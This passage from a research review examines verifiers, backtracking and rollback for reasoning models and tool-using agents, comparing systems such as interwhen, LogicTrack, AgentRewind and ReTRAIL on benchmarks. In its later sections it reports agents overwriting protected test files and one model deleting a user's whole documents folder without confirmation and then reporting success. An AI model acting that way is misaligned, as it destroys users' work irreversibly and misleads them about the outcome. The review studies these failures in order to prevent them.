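The second term covers errors that the verifier misses, which the model may still repair by itself. But suppose the verifier also raises a false alarm on a correct trace with probability f, and the trace stays correct after a false alarm with probability s. A correct trace then goes wrong with probability

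e = (1 − f)δ + f(1 − s),

and the long-run probability of being correct is r/(r + e).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model makes an error on 2% of steps and repairs a wrong trace 10% of the time at each step. Without a verifier, its trace is correct with probability 0.10/0.12, or 0.833. Suppose a verifier then detects 80% of wrong states and raises false alarms on 2% of correct ones. Its feedback on a wrong state leads to a repair half the time, and a false alarm leaves the trace correct 95% of the time. The repair rate becomes r = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42 and the error rate becomes e = 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0206, so the probability of a correct trace rises to r/(r + e), or 0.953.

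If the model instead repairs itself 50% of the time at each step, it reaches 0.962 alone and 0.960 with the verifier. Feedback no longer makes repair more likely, so the verifier only does harm, through false alarms. With these numbers, the verifier stops helping once the self-repair rate exceeds about 48%. Without false alarms, it would stop helping at exactly 50%, the repair rate after feedback.

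A verifier can also become obsolete because errors become rare. With self-repair back at 10%, the verifier stays useful until the model makes fewer than about one error in 3,200 steps. Below that rate, the harm from its false alarms outweighs the benefit of the repairs it helps make.

A backtracking model's need for an outside verifier depends on how well it repairs errors alone compared with after a warning. The average repair rate can also mislead, because some errors are much harder for a model to notice than others. Suppose half of its errors are slips that it has a 95% chance of repairing at each step, and the other half are misunderstandings that it has a 5% chance of repairing. The average is still 50%, but the misunderstandings last about 20 steps each, and the probability that the trace is correct is only 0.83. Adding the same verifier raises this to 0.96. Even if feedback repaired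 only one misunderstanding in ten at each attempt, the probability would be 0.88.

The team estimated the rates from telecom logs for two rules whose violations are easy to identify. Without the verifier, the model went wrong 45% of the time and never recovered (γ = 0). With it, the team estimated that every error was detected and repaired, with no false alarms. Compliance with the two rules rose from 0.62 to 1.00. The formula predicts long-run values of 0 and 0.69, so it correctly predicts an increase but gets the size wrong. One reason is that these episodes are short, while the formula describes very long ones. Another may be that interwhen checks data-changing actions before they take effect, so the violations it catches are never counted.

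False alarms are a bigger risk when the rules are vague. AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, has a broad list of failures to avoid. With interwhen, the safety score rose from 48.8% to 72.3%, but helpfulness on tasks that could be completed safely fell from 98.2% to 89.3%. Where false alarms are likely, Bhat and colleagues suggest milder messages that the model may ignore. In the formula, these should raise s but would probably also lower φ.

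### An algebra checker for ordinary derivations

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, avoid the second run of the model. As the model writes, their program searches the text for completed equations and passes each one to a computer algebra system, which substitutes sample numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. This takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. If the sides differ, the program deletes whatever follows the false equation, adds a message with the two conflicting values and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per question.

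They tested three models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, running each problem five times with the checker and five times without.

| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with checker (%) | Extra tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 62.4 | 68.0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 23.4 | 24.8 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 7 |

The checker yields modest gains for very little compute. As expected, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers in which it found a false equation and barely changed among the rest.

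The checker helped most on problems the model sometimes solved. The researchers sorted problems by how many of four runs without the checker were right, then measured the gain on a fifth run. For the 30-billion-parameter model, problems with one to three right answers gained more than 8 points and accounted for 82% of the improvement. Problems the model always solved had little room to improve, and those it never solved usually needed more than a corrected equation.

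Majority voting can also help with inconsistent answers, and the paper doesn't compare it with the checker. But a three-way vote triples the number of tokens, while the checker adds 6% to 7%. A vote would also usually fail on a problem that the model solves only one time in four.

Many of the interventions were probably unnecessary. The checker flagged at least 53% of the 30-billion-parameter model's answers, but the model got only 37.6% wrong when it ran without the checker. The checker found a violation in at most 72% of any model's wrong answers. So about half or more of the flagged answers would have been right anyway, either because the model recovered by itself or because the flag was a false alarm.

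The checker can raise a false alarm on the earlier algebra problem. It tests whether an equation holds for all values of its variables. It skips equations whose two sides contain different variables, which excludes many equations that are meant to be solved. But the correct step 2, 5x = 2(3x − 7), has x on both sides and holds only when x = 14. Under the rules that Elimelech and colleagues describe, the checker would probably reject it. It would correctly reject the incorrect expansion if the model wrote it as 2(3x − 7) = 6x + 14. The method therefore suits tasks such as simplifying expressions better than word problems, where it would also miss a misreading of the question.

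The two Qwen models are instruction-tuned, not dedicated thinking models, so the results don't show how much the checker would add to trained backtracking. A thinking model might already correct many of these slips, in which case it would gain less from the checker, as the thinking model did on ZebraLogic.

### Keeping the wrong step or deleting it

The algebra checker keeps the false equation, and interwhen keeps everything before the checkpoint, including the faulty move, so both systems' messages can refer to the error directly. Keeping failed attempts can also help prevent the model from repeating them. In Game of 24, interwhen's message tells the model not to reuse any expression it has already tried, which resembles the penalty on failed steps in Wolf and colleagues' theory.

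The model may keep building on the faulty text. The algebra checker limits this by acting quickly. Its rollbacks discard an average of 1.4 to 15.6 tokens, depending on the model, so the model has built almost nothing on the error. With interwhen, up to 40 blank lines can separate an error from the next checkpoint, and the text between them stays in the context. Restarting before the error would require locating the first error, which interwhen avoids.

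*LogicTrack* deletes the failed step instead. The model writes each step as premises, any background assumptions and a conclusion. A language model translates these into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows by looking for a case where the premises hold but the conclusion doesn't. The step's score combines this result with a check that its premises come from the problem. If the solver can't decide, the step gets partial credit. If the score or the running average falls below a cut-off, the system removes the step and asks for a new one, adding a short description of what failed.

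This made the reasoning much easier to verify but had mixed effects on accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on SARA, a set of questions about tax law, the share of steps that failed the solver's check fell from 39% to 10%, and accuracy rose from 52.9% to 63.6%. But across seven models and eight datasets, accuracy rose in 29 cases, fell in 18 and stayed the same in 9. Averaged over the datasets, it rose by 6.4 points for GPT-4o-mini but by only 0.6 for Gemini-2.5 and 1.3 for GPT-5-nano.

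Verifiability and accuracy can differ because a model can reach the right answer through a step that the solver cannot verify. Deleting that step gives the model a chance to go wrong.

The results don't show whether keeping or deleting rejected steps is better in general, because these systems also differ in their verifiers, tasks and models. A direct test would use the same verifier, model and message in every run, but keep the rejected step in half the runs and delete it in the other half. The main experiments in these papers don't include such a test. For now, keeping the step seems reasonable when the check comes immediately and the message is specific. The case for deleting it is stronger when the model has already built on the error, since Yang and colleagues found that models recovered poorly with misleading reasoning still in view.

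### When a learned score pulls the trigger

An exact checker can only act on errors that someone knows how to test for. A PRM can score any step, but less reliably.

*Adaptive Rectification Sampling for Test-Time Compute Scaling* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a low PRM score to trigger reflection. If step 3, for example, scores below a cut-off, the program adds a sentence beginning with "Wait!" that tells the model there may be a mistake in step 3 and asks it to rethink from there. The step stays in the context. The message gives a location but no reason, so it offers little more than the bare "Wait" that helped ordinary models deal with planted errors.

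The team tested three ordinary models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, sampling 2 to 32 solutions per problem and using the PRM to choose among them. On the easy GSM8K problems, the triggers usually helped a little. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse with the triggers at every sample count except 32. The researchers suggest that the PRM was a poor guide to these problems and that models sometimes changed correct steps into wrong ones.

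On MATH-500, the triggers also made solutions from the smaller models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, 74% and 79% longer. Drawing twice as many ordinary solutions would take slightly more tokens than adding triggers. With answers chosen by a vote weighted by PRM scores, doubling the samples did better than adding triggers in six of eight comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. The token comparison leaves out the compute needed to run the PRM, which both approaches use.

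One of the paper's examples shows that a right answer doesn't guarantee a sound repair. Twenty chickens each eat three cups of feed a day, spread over three meals. After the trigger, the model calculated the daily total as 3 meals times 20 chickens. A check on the final answer would accept this solution, but the total of 60 is correct only because the number of meals happens to equal the number of cups each chicken eats.

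*HeteroReason* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It builds on speculative reasoning, which saves time by having a small model draft each step and a PRM score it. If the score is below 0.7, a larger model writes the step instead. Ordinarily the system then has to move on, even if the larger model's step also scores badly. In *HeteroReason*, two low scores in a row send the system back to an earlier step, on the assumption that the earlier reasoning is at fault. The system looks for a recent step that the small model wrote and the PRM accepted, deletes everything after it and continues from there. It can do this up to five times per problem.

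Going back only when both models' steps score low should reduce needless rollbacks, and going back more than one step can remove an error that the PRM detected late. Across four mathematics benchmarks, backtracking raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points when the larger model had 7 billion parameters and 5.0 points when it had 1.5 billion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker model's failure to repair bad drafts. But both scores can also be low because the step is hard or the PRM misjudges this kind of problem, and going back would then discard good work. None of the generators was a dedicated reasoning model that could have backtracked without the rule.

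### What the feedback should contain

A trigger can include more or less help with fixing the error. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested this on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The model writes one step at a time, and a separate verifier, fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, checks whether the passages support each step. If they don't, the verifier describes the error and how to fix it.

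Across five small and medium-sized models, accuracy averaged 76.7% without checks, 75.2% when each model checked its own steps, and 85.6% with the outside verifier. Guidance improved accuracy more than diagnosis did. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.6% without checks, 77.9% with diagnosis alone, and 85.4% with either guidance alone or both together.

This may test help from a second model more than verification. The verifier learned from worked solutions to the same kinds of questions, and its guidance can point toward the next fact. With its help, all five models rose from between 67% and 81% to between 84% and 86%. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a particular generator. The narrow final range also suggests that the verifier was responsible for much of the performance.

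Stronger models gained less. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 86.7% to 90.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0% to 88.0%. Each gain is only about ten of the 300 questions, and GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse with the verifier on the hardest of the three datasets.

### Training on the verifier's corrections

A verifier can also produce training data that might make the verifier unnecessary. *LogicTrack* turns its corrections into about 6,000 training traces, each containing a step the system rejected, a special word that signals backtracking, and a corrected continuation that passed the checks. The model fine-tuned on these traces can backtrack without the solver.

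The fine-tuned models were more accurate than the original models with the solver. Accuracy was 68.1% compared with 56.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 63.1% compared with 52.8% for Mistral-7B, and 71.2% compared with 70.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the solver could verify less of the fine-tuned models' reasoning. When each right answer is weighted by the share of its steps that the solver verifies, the original Llama scored 32.1% alone and 47.2% with the solver, while the fine-tuned Llama scored 39.2%.

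Fine-tuning on the benchmarks' own training questions could explain much of the accuracy gain, whether or not the traces contained backtracking. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on traces without backtracking did produce less verifiable reasoning on every dataset, but that comparison doesn't measure how many more correct answers came from training on backtracking traces.

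## Agents whose mistakes change the world outside the text

When a model writes a false equation, the error exists only in its trace, and a program can remove it by cutting the text. An agent also uses tools to edit files, change database records and send messages. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore divides an agent's state into its context, which truncation can always return to an earlier point, and the state of the world, which can be restored only if the agent's actions can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing and a renamed folder can be given its old name back, but sending an email can't be undone.

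Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini that had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalog a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed to test whether the library rejects bad input, so they had to stay unchanged. The agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalog program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent later wrote new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents did not match the originals, and the agent met nine of the ten requirements. It could work out by reflecting that it had used the wrong mode, but not what the lost files had contained.

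Starting over restored the six files but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 fresh attempts met every requirement. The agent succeeded only when it could return to the point just before it ran the catalog program, when the repairs were done and the files were still intact.

### Repairing a mistake that the tools report as a success

An agent may not notice such a mistake. If it turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool still reports success. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in customer service, scripted tool use and everyday apps. They restored the environment to the moment after each mistake and had up to twelve models continue from there, in 5,760 runs. The model got either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or guidance on repairing the damage. A full recovery meant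 correcting the mistake, damaging nothing else, finishing the task and, in customer service, telling the user about the mistake. The best model fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and 27% with guidance.

In scripted tool use, 19 of the mistakes had a demonstrated fix, which gave 228 runs under each condition. Telling the agent that it had made a mistake, or where the mistake was, barely changed the number of corrections, while guidance raised it from 10 to 70. Unlike a model that only has to rewrite a deleted step, an agent that has changed a record has to find an action that reverses the change, which can be harder than the original task.

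Checks on the final result can miss these errors too. Of the 84 runs that completed their task in the everyday apps, 40 left the original mistake in place, including cases with a duplicate payment. Outcome-based reinforcement learning that relied on the same check would reward all 40.

### Whether past errors make new ones likelier

An agent's failed attempts usually stay in its context as well. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests whether seeing them leads to more errors. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counts as right if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

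If a model always had a 99% chance of getting the next turn right, its chance of having made no mistakes would stay above 50% for 68 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn but fell below that 50% mark within 15 turns. The models answered without thinking first, and they became less accurate on individual turns as the task went on.

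Longer contexts could cause this decline by themselves. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even with an error-free history, and fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a history full of wrong answers.

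Telling models to recheck their previous total on every turn, and recalculate it if necessary, did not solve the problem. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks themselves.

Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns worked better, letting it keep going for longer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly finds that removing a model's past responses from multi-turn mathematics problems restores some of the lost accuracy. But the running-total task suits this remedy unusually well, because the next total depends only on the last one and the new word. A coding agent that no longer sees its earlier edits may lose information it needs.

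With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were correct. Increasing model size or adding instructions to check had not achieved this, and ordinary models still self-conditioned when prompted to think step by step. This is good evidence that trained reasoning can remove one reason for deleting failed text.

However, the training may not fully explain the result. The Qwen3 models' thoughts from earlier turns were no longer in the context, only their answers, so something outside the models was already managing the context. The researchers could not test this separately on ordinary models, which stopped reasoning step by step when their earlier reasoning was removed. The thinking models also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. They could probably do without them because they could recompute the total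 from the dictionary and words still in the context, whereas an agent that has overwritten a file has no such record to work from.

It is also unclear how common self-conditioning is in real agent work. The researchers estimate from published descriptions of failed runs that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text world. They looked for agents that kept repeating mistakes, but an agent that simply can't do a task would also repeat itself. In newer evidence from *Pigeonholing* (2026), mistakes in the context reduced the performance of strong models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in programming.

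### Why rollback systems keep a note

Deleting a failed tool call from the context before retrying can make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on tool calls that had just failed. With the failed call and its error message in the context, the probability of repeating that call, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The wording of the call accounted for 83% of the effect, and telling the model that the call had failed made little difference. But deleting the call and retrying made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, since a model that always chooses its most likely output will produce the same output from the same context.

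Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The wording had less influence in larger models, so these figures may not hold for the models that run most agents. Still, the experiment supports restoring an earlier context with a note about what went wrong, as three recent systems do.

### AgentRewind

AgentRewind saves the context and the working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it can't make further progress, it triggers a rewind itself and chooses the checkpoint. The system then restores the context and the files and adds the agent's summary of what it tried and learned.

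Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. They compared it with continuing from the current state, restarting with notes, and continuing while a safety model reviewed each action. AgentRewind did best. With GPT-5.4, it completed 87.8% of tasks, compared with 62.2% for the agent that simply continued. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%, and restarting with notes reached 70.8%. MettleBench contains many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, which may explain the difference. The runs had no limit on steps or tokens, so the comparisons don't hold compute equal.

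A further test removed one part of the system at a time.

| What the system restores or keeps | MettleBench tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent continues) | 62.2 |
| Files, context and summary | 87.8 |
| Context and summary, but not files | 43.9 |
| Files and summary, but not context | 65.9 |
| Files and context, but no summary | 51.2 |

Rewinding the context without the files was much worse than not rewinding at all. The agent's context then describes the files as they were before the mistake, but the files are still damaged. Methods that cut a reasoning trace and resample could therefore do harm if applied unchanged to an agent.

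The agent decides when to rewind, but it gets help detecting failure. Each time the agent submits its work, a program reports the first unmet requirement. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on this outside validation to identify stalled runs.

### Rollback-Induced Reflection

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, give the agent less control. In their system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, the agent can only request a rollback, and a reviewer decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also inspects the run every four to eight steps without waiting for a request. A selector then looks for the latest checkpoint unaffected by the cause of the failure. The agent, reviewer and selector all use the same language model, so they may make the same mistakes.

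After a rollback, the system keeps the goal, facts learned about the environment, the milestones reached in earlier attempts and an analysis of the last failure. It leaves out claims about the current state because the rollback may have made them false. For example, if an agent picked up a key before the rollback, the system keeps the key's original location but not the claim that the agent is holding it.

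The tests covered ALFWorld, GAIA and ScienceWorld, which consists of simulated science experiments. The researchers compared the system with a plain agent and four methods that use reflection, search or rollback. The system's average success rate across the three benchmarks was higher than the best alternative's by 3.09 points with Qwen3-14B, 6.57 with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.04 with Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V3, the best alternative was the plain agent, because the other four methods all lowered the agent's success rate.

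The system beat the plain agent by 7.8 points with Qwen3-14B, the weakest model, and by 4.6 with Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest. But the stronger model had fewer failures to fix. The system removed about 13% of the weaker model's failures and 16% of the stronger one's, so these results don't suggest that better models need it less.

The scheduled reviews seem to help beyond the reviews the agent prompts itself. On ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 73.4% of tasks when only the agent could prompt a review, and in 79.7% with the full system. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 73.4% and 76.8%. But when DeepSeek-V3 had both kinds of review on a fixed schedule, success fell to 69.0%, lower than with either kind alone. Either the timing matters or the comparisons are noisy.

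In one GAIA run, the agent tried to open a spreadsheet with several programs that weren't available, repeated an earlier command and never asked to go back. A scheduled review ended the attempt, and the agent then found the answer by extracting plain text from the file. The failed commands had done no damage, so suggesting a change of approach might have worked just as well.

The note can also preserve a mistake. An ALFWorld agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand, so it couldn't pick up anything else. The reviewer misread the problem, and the system recorded that the agent could not interact with the cloth. A later rollback returned the agent to the start with an empty hand but left the wrong diagnosis in place, and the agent picked up the towel again and eventually ran out of steps.

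### Training an agent to go back

Both systems use prompts to tell an existing model when to consider going back. ReTRAIL, the method in *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026), instead uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to decide when to rewind. The model also chooses the checkpoint and writes a note about the abandoned attempt. A program outside the model restores the environment, either from a snapshot or by resetting the task and replaying the earlier actions.

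The training rewards actions and notes separately. For actions, it compares different continuations from the same state. A rewind ends a continuation with no further reward, so it ranks above continuations that go on to lose reward and below those that gain it. The reward for a note is the progress of the new attempt minus that of the abandoned one. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a note earns 5 if the abandoned attempt ended nine moves from a solution and the new one ended four moves away.

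The decision to rewind gets no credit for what happens afterwards, so the model learns when to rewind mainly from how badly things go when it carries on. Ye and colleagues suggest more direct feedback as future work.

The experiments compared ReTRAIL with prompted agents, including a rollback method, and with five other training methods. The table gives average success rates, in percent, across Sokoban, MineSweeper, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld for ReTRAIL and four of those training methods. GRPO is the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, GiGPO and BEACON give more detailed feedback on individual actions, and LaMer trains a model to learn from its earlier complete attempts. The last column gives the success rates when a program also detects fatal errors and lets the agent go back, for up to three attempts in total.

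| Training method | No rewind | Agent may rewind | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 64.7 | 72.3 |
| GiGPO | 71.0 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| BEACON | 71.0 | 69.9 | 76.9 |
| LaMer | 67.7 | 68.0 | 77.5 |
| ReTRAIL | 71.2 | 76.8 | 89.7 |

Giving the other models a rewind tool made little difference and usually lowered their scores slightly. Only the model trained with the tool made good use of it, gaining 1.3 to 10.9 points depending on the benchmark. This gain supports the view that training can teach a model when to abandon a path. But however much it is trained, the model can return to an earlier state only if an outside program has saved that state or can rebuild it.

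The largest gain was on MineSweeper, where ReTRAIL's success rate rose from 63.5% with the agent's own rewinds to 95.3% with up to three attempts. An agent that hits a mine learns where it is, and the rewind then cancels the explosion. The gain probably overstates what agents could achieve elsewhere, because outside a game they can rarely learn from a disaster and then undo it.

### Checks before actions that cannot be undone

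These systems can restore only what they control. AgentRewind, for example, restores working files but not the effects of network requests. When an action has effects the system can't undo, rolling back may make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of rollback in five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment. An agent could pay twice if its context is rolled back to a point before the payment but the money has already been sent.

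Such actions have to be checked before the agent takes them, as interwhen does when it blocks forbidden changes to data in its telecom tests. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 mistakes they studied were impossible to correct. In the cases where they could identify when correction became impossible, it was at the mistaken action itself, so even an immediate warning afterwards would have been too late.

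A reasoning model can reconsider a command repeatedly before sending it, but it may not do so. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, without asking for confirmation, and reported success.

Exact checks can stop some bad actions with little computation. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a program that examines shell commands before they run. It flagged 95.8% of invalid commands, but also 10.0% of valid ones. A command that deletes the wrong folder is still valid, so this kind of check would let it through. To stop it, the agent has to know what the user wanted, which may mean asking them.

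The format of an action also affects whether an agent can recover from a mistake. In Althoubi's tests, code edits that identified their target by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time without raising an error. When something was wrong, edits that quoted the text to replace failed without changing the file, which lets the agent try again.

An alarm should go off at a lower chance of a mistake when there is no second try. Suppose asking the user takes one minute, wrongly deleting a folder would destroy ten hours of work, and the user would always catch the mistake. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 600. Most alarms at that cut-off could be false, which would quickly use up the retries in a resampling loop but is acceptable for an action the agent seldom takes.
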